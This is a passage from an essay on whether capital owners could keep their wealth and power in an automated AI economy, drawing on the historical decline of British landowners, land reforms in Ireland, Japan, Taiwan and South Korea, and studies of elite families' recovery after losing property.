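Public funds and individual shares therefore have an advantage over taxes once citizens have them, because shareholders are owed dividends wherever the company goes, provided its new host country respects foreign shareholders. But owners could leave before the transfer, or put their next investment into a new company that owes citizens nothing. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to discourage this by basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country. A company that moved its factories abroad would still have to pay unless it sold nothing to the country's people.

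Mobile capital could make owners less hostile to democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson expect elites to resist democracy most when their wealth is easy to tax, as land is. Someone who can move a fortune abroad has less reason to back a coup, but voters also have less to gain from winning an election because that fortune is harder to tax.

Workers can still strike, but they may soon lose that power. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, people who expect to lose their power should use it to win something that will last. The Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in 19th-century Britain, understood this. One of them, J. R. Stephens, demanded the vote as the way to secure a good coat, roof and dinner for working men. People in today's democracies already have the vote, so the equivalent demand would be for voting shares, held directly or through a public fund. The 5% stakes that Sam Altman has suggested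 would be a modest version. Workers would have more bargaining power if they made this demand while companies still needed them.

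## What happened to earlier owners when economies changed?

Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of Europe's wealth and much of its political power. By the middle of the 20th century they had lost most of both. Beren Millidge expects the same to happen to human owners in an AI economy. The comparison depends on why the landowners lost their wealth and power, and machines were only part of the reason.

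### How British landowners lost their lead

Piketty and Zucman (2013) found in *Capital is Back* that farmland in Britain and France was worth four to five years of national income around 1700. Total wealth was six to eight years of income, so farmland made up more than half of it. Today its share is negligible, because housing, offices, machines and patents have taken its place. Much of this decline was dilution, which didn't require anyone to seize land. Other industries grew, and farming shrank from over two thirds of national income to a few percent.

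British landowners stayed ahead for a long time even as their share of the economy was diluted. In the 1870s some 7,500 families owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). The historian W. D. Rubinstein studied the fortunes people left at death and found that landowners made up more than half of the very rich until about 1880. In 1880, a century after the first cotton mills, noble and gentry families still supplied 394 of the 652 MPs. By the interwar years, landed families supplied barely a tenth.

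Cheap imported grain caused much of the early damage to British landowners. Railways reached the North American prairies in the late 1870s, and steamships carried the wheat to Europe. British wheat sold for around 57 shillings a quarter (about 220 kilograms) in 1872 and 23 shillings in 1894. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Piketty and Zucman's figures help explain why. Farmland in the early United States was worth only one to two years of national income, compared with three to four in Europe, partly because land was so plentiful that another acre added little. Once transport was cheap, Britain could make its bread from wheat grown on that land, which hurt a landowner in Norfolk much as adding millions of acres to England would have.

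Technology made the imports possible, but governments chose whether to let them in. Germany put a tariff on grain in 1879, which protected its landowners, and France raised its own tariffs in the 1880s. Britain, where most voters bought bread and had no wheat to sell, continued to import grain without a tariff.

Landowners who owned more than farms did better. If farmland lost two thirds of its value, a family with £1 million in farmland would have £333,000 left, but it would have £667,000 if it had first moved half the money into railway shares that kept their value. The Dukes of Westminster and Bedford owned large parts of London and came through the farm slump fairly well. The Marquesses of Bute built docks at Cardiff and collected royalties on Welsh coal.

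But businesspeople had overtaken even these landowners by the 1920s. *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich* (Scott, 2021) uses a tax office list of 438 people with incomes above £50,000 in 1928/9, roughly what £1 million of capital would earn. Landowners made up 9.4% of the people Scott could classify, compared with 15.9% of the millionaires in Rubinstein's records of deaths from 1920 to 1939, though Scott thinks death records exaggerate landed wealth. The Dukes of Bedford and Westminster ranked seventh and eighth, with incomes of £360,000 and £336,000. The shipping magnate Sir John Ellerman, whose father had left £600, had an income of £1,553,000.

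### War, taxes and the vote

Britain's top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950. The 10th Duke of Devonshire tried to avoid the tax by giving his property away, but he died in 1950, a few months too early for the gifts to be exempt. His family gave up Hardwick Hall and several famous works of art to help pay the bill. They still live at Chatsworth, their main house.

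Many landowners in England and Wales sold their land in the early twentieth century. In 1921 a property magazine announced that a quarter of the two countries had changed hands in four years, or six to eight million acres, according to *England Changing Hands*. Historians have repeated this figure, though Lawrence Stone, reviewing Cannadine in the London Review of Books, asked how anyone could have known it. The broad change is clearer, with farmers owning about a tenth of the farmland in 1914 and over a third by 1927, mostly because tenants had bought the farms they rented.

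Landowners could increase their income by selling their land and investing the money in securities. The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that land yielded about 3% in the 1920s, while shares and bonds yielded 7% to 8%. At those rates, an estate worth £100,000 brought in about £3,000 a year, while the same amount in securities could bring in £7,000 to £8,000. But sellers lost power over tenants and villages, and many families sold only after land prices had fallen a long way.

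Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, tested the usual account of that decline using official valuations of what 3,074 hereditary peers left at death. Average wealth held up through the farm slump. When peers are grouped by the year they inherited their titles, their average wealth began to fall only in the early 1920s, just after the top inheritance tax rate had doubled. In The Conversation, Bond and Morton put the average at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the 20th century and about £5 million later.

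Bond and Morton found no link between peers' wealth and farmland prices, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their figures leave out land that families had tied up in legal settlements, including many of the largest estates. The figures also leave out trusts, so some of the later decline in recorded wealth may reflect wealth that families sheltered from tax rather than lost.

The rich in general also lost much of their share of Britain's wealth, with the top 1% going from about 70% around 1900 to less than 20% in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton's earlier paper, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), compares families with old landed titles to those with newer titles that governments had created for businessmen. The businessmen's families started out much richer, but the gap disappeared over time. Industry and trade had made businesspeople richer than landowners,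 and then war and taxation shrank both groups' fortunes. An owner today who successfully switched to the newest kind of capital would be safe from being overtaken as the landowners were, but not from war and taxation.

Landowners had already lost their power to block such taxes. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes, and in 1911 Parliament took away the Lords' right to veto tax and spending laws. Peers accepted this partly because the government threatened to create hundreds of new peers who would vote for it.

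Some families recovered after 1960. Stone credits profitable farming, clever lawyers, paying visitors and the soaring price of old paintings. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* finds that the estates left by peers have returned to Victorian levels when adjusted for inflation, but are still smaller relative to the economy than they were then.

### Transfers that took only a few years

In Ireland, tenants hastened land reform by organising, from 1879, to withhold rent and to shun anyone who took over an evicted family's farm. In 1881 Parliament let courts set fair rents, and it later lent tenants the money to buy their farms. The most generous of these laws, in 1903, usually gave landlords more than twenty years' rent and added a 12% bonus from the state. By 1914 the policy had affected the owners of around 11 million acres, according to The Spectator (1990). Irish landlords lost their position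 as a class, but most were paid for their land.

The change was faster in Japan, where until 1871 about 260 lords governed their own domains and paid hereditary warriors, the samurai, a yearly stipend. The new central government gathered several thousand soldiers in Tokyo and then abolished every domain by decree. It compensated the lords by taking over their debts and giving each a tenth of his domain's revenue as personal income.

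The stipends took roughly a third of the government's revenue, so in 1876 it replaced them with bonds. People with the largest stipends got bonds worth five years' income, at 5% interest. Someone who had received 1,000 yen a year now received 250. The smallest stipends became bonds worth fourteen years' income at 7%, which paid almost as much as before until inflation reduced their value. Samurai in the south-west rebelled in 1877, and an army of mostly conscripted commoners defeated them. Many former lords did well, since a quarter of their old income was still a large sum. They pooled their bonds to found what was then the country's largest bank, and invested in railways.

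After the Second World War, the American occupation made Japan's government buy nearly all rented farmland and sell it to the tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth. The law fixed the price in yen, and inflation soon made the payments to landlords almost worthless.

Taiwan's government bought out landlords in 1953 for two and a half times the yearly harvest. It had already capped rents at 37.5% of the main crop, so the payment equaled about 6.7 years' rent. Landlords received 70% of the payment in bonds payable in rice or sweet potatoes, which protected them from inflation, and 30% in shares of state companies. Many sold their shares cheaply, but the Koo family kept theirs, bought more and built an industrial fortune around Taiwan Cement.

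South Korea paid landlords one and a half times the yearly harvest of the land it took, or about three years' rent at the traditional rate of half the crop. It paid them in bonds. The Korean War then brought high inflation, and many landlords sold their bonds for a fraction of their face value.

| Transfer | What owners received | Who held force |
|---|---|---|
| Irish estates, from 1903 | Usually over 20 years' rent, plus a bonus | A British government that wanted landlords to agree |
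| Japanese stipends, 1876 | Bonds worth 5 to 14 years' income | A new government with a conscript army |
| Japanese farmland, 1946–50 | A fixed price that inflation wiped out | The American occupation |
| Taiwanese farmland, 1953 | About 6.7 years' rent, in crop bonds and shares | An army from mainland China |
| South Korean farmland, from 1950 | About 3 years' rent, in bonds that lost value | A government with American backing |

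Owners got the best terms where the government still wanted their consent. In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus argues that rulers redistribute land to break a rival group and win followers, and that they do so when they don't depend on landowners for support and no court or parliament can stop them. Dictators have therefore often redistributed more than democracies. In Peru, the officers who seized power in 1968 had few ties to the great estates, and their government took close to half of all private farmland.

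Taiwan fits this theory well. The Nationalists had done little about landlords when they governed mainland China, where many of their supporters owned land. After they fled to Taiwan in 1949, they owed nothing to the landlords there. In South Korea, many landlords belonged to a party that opposed the president.

If Albertus is right, owners in an automated economy should worry less about public resentment than about whether the people in power need them. It also matters who can run the property after the owners lose it. Tenants in all these countries already knew how to farm the land, so harvests didn't depend on the landlord. AI managers could make it just as easy to transfer a mine or a factory to new owners.

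### Do rich families come back?

Before the Civil War, enslaved people made up about half of white Southerners' wealth. Emancipation ended that property, and almost no owner received compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38% for the median white Southern household and by 75% for the one at the 90th percentile.

*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Those with more slave wealth had lost more by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up by 1940.

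In a 2019 working paper, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson followed families by matching names, ages and birthplaces across censuses, but they could match only about one person in five. The 1900 census didn't ask about wealth, so they estimated it from each son's occupation and county. They think marriage helped slaveholders' sons recover most, because the sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less. Inherited business skill seems to have mattered less.

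These sons caught up with other white Southerners but not with Northerners. In 1870, even Southerners who had probably owned no slaves held less than half the wealth of Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. The slaveholding families recovered partly because most planters had kept their land and Southern states passed laws that made it hard for freed people to leave an employer.

China's Communists took landlords' land around 1950 and killed at least several hundred thousand people in the process. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 then closed many schools and universities, through which educated families might have passed on their advantages. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) combined archives with modern censuses and surveys, and found that the revolutions made people more equal for a generation. But people whose grandparents belonged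 to the old elite now earn 16% more than others and have over 11% more schooling. They also find signs that these families passed on knowledge and values, and that networks of relatives survived.

Huang Guangyu, a landlord's grandson, collected rubbish as a child and later founded a large electronics retailer, according to NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again*. He is an extreme case. An income 16% above other people's is a comfortable advantage, but it doesn't give anyone control of a village, let alone an economy, and the Communist Party kept that control throughout.

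In *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2016), Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence's tax records of 1427 with those of taxpayers in 2011. People whose surname was 1% richer in 1427 were about 0.02% richer in 2011. If one family was a hundred times as rich as another in 1427, people with its surname would be only about 10% richer in 2011. Any difference is remarkable after almost six centuries, but nearly all of the original one has gone. People who share a surname may not descend from the same family, and the method misses surnames that died out or moved away.

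So families can stay well off long after they have lost their original property. This is good news for an owner who cares about her grandchildren's comfort, but it is weak evidence about whether she would keep control of her capital.

### Rights that survive on paper

Owners can also lose the benefits of a right that stays in force. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe four ways rules change. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. Layering adds new rules to old ones. Drift happens when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. Conversion happens when people use an existing rule for a new purpose.

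| Type of change | What happened to earlier owners | What could happen to the example firm |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Japan replaced the lords' domains with prefectures | A law cancels the shares |
| Layering | Irish landlords kept their titles, but courts began to set their rents | Shareholders keep their votes, but an official must approve each new AI system |
| Drift | English landlords kept the right to rent, but cheap wheat made it worth less | Shareholders can still question the managers once a year, after 365 million AI decisions |
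| Conversion | Families used trusts, which had long kept estates together, to avoid tax | Directors use their duty to protect the firm as a reason to pay no dividends |

Mahoney and Thelen expect the way rules change to depend on how strong a veto defenders of the old rules have and how much freedom people have in applying the rules. When the veto is strong, opponents add new rules alongside the old ones or let the old ones go out of date. When it is weak, opponents can replace the old rules or use them for a different purpose. Owners strong enough to block a law that cancels their shares may therefore still lose a lot if the rules that protect them go out of date.

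Drift is especially hard for owners to resist because it happens without anyone proposing a change they could veto. To restore the old effect, they have to get a new rule passed. British landlords could have recovered some of their income with a tariff on wheat, but they could no longer persuade the country to accept one. The example firm's shareholders would similarly have to win new rights to inspect its AI systems, perhaps from managers who liked the existing arrangement.

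Layering can also make displacement easier. After courts cut Irish rents and made eviction difficult, landlords had less reason to keep their estates, and many were glad to sell. Shareholders whose votes no longer decided anything might accept a buyout for the same reason.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Many of today's owners already hold the new kind of capital. A duke who owned only farmland had to sell some of it before he could buy a cotton mill. Someone with shares in large technology companies owns part of the businesses that build AI, and would gain if those companies came to dominate the economy. The comparison with the aristocracy better fits people whose wealth is mostly in ordinary houses or older industries.

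The people who overtook the landowners were also human, and they wanted many of the things landowners had. Industrialists gave money to political parties in return for titles, and some bought country houses. Bankers' daughters married into old families, and eight of these families formed ties with the Barings alone. A landowning family could therefore fall behind and still share in the new wealth through marriage or a seat on a company board. If AI systems came to own capital, they might have no use for titles, and they wouldn't marry into existing families. They also wouldn't have to leave their fortunes to heirs, so there might be no inheritance to tax.

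Every earlier economy needed human labour, and this often worked against owners. Irish tenants could withhold rent because landlords couldn't easily replace all of them. Governments fighting the world wars needed millions of soldiers, and Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that taxes on the rich rose so steeply because people who had risked their lives expected the wealthy to sacrifice too. A country that fought with machines would not face this demand from soldiers. Full automation could therefore spare owners some of the pressures that brought down the landowners.

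Full automation would make it harder for families to recover from losing their property. The grandsons of slaveholders and Chinese landlords recovered largely through schooling, useful connections and well-paid work. Under full automation, a family that lost its capital could still educate its children, but their education would no longer help them earn the money to buy capital again.
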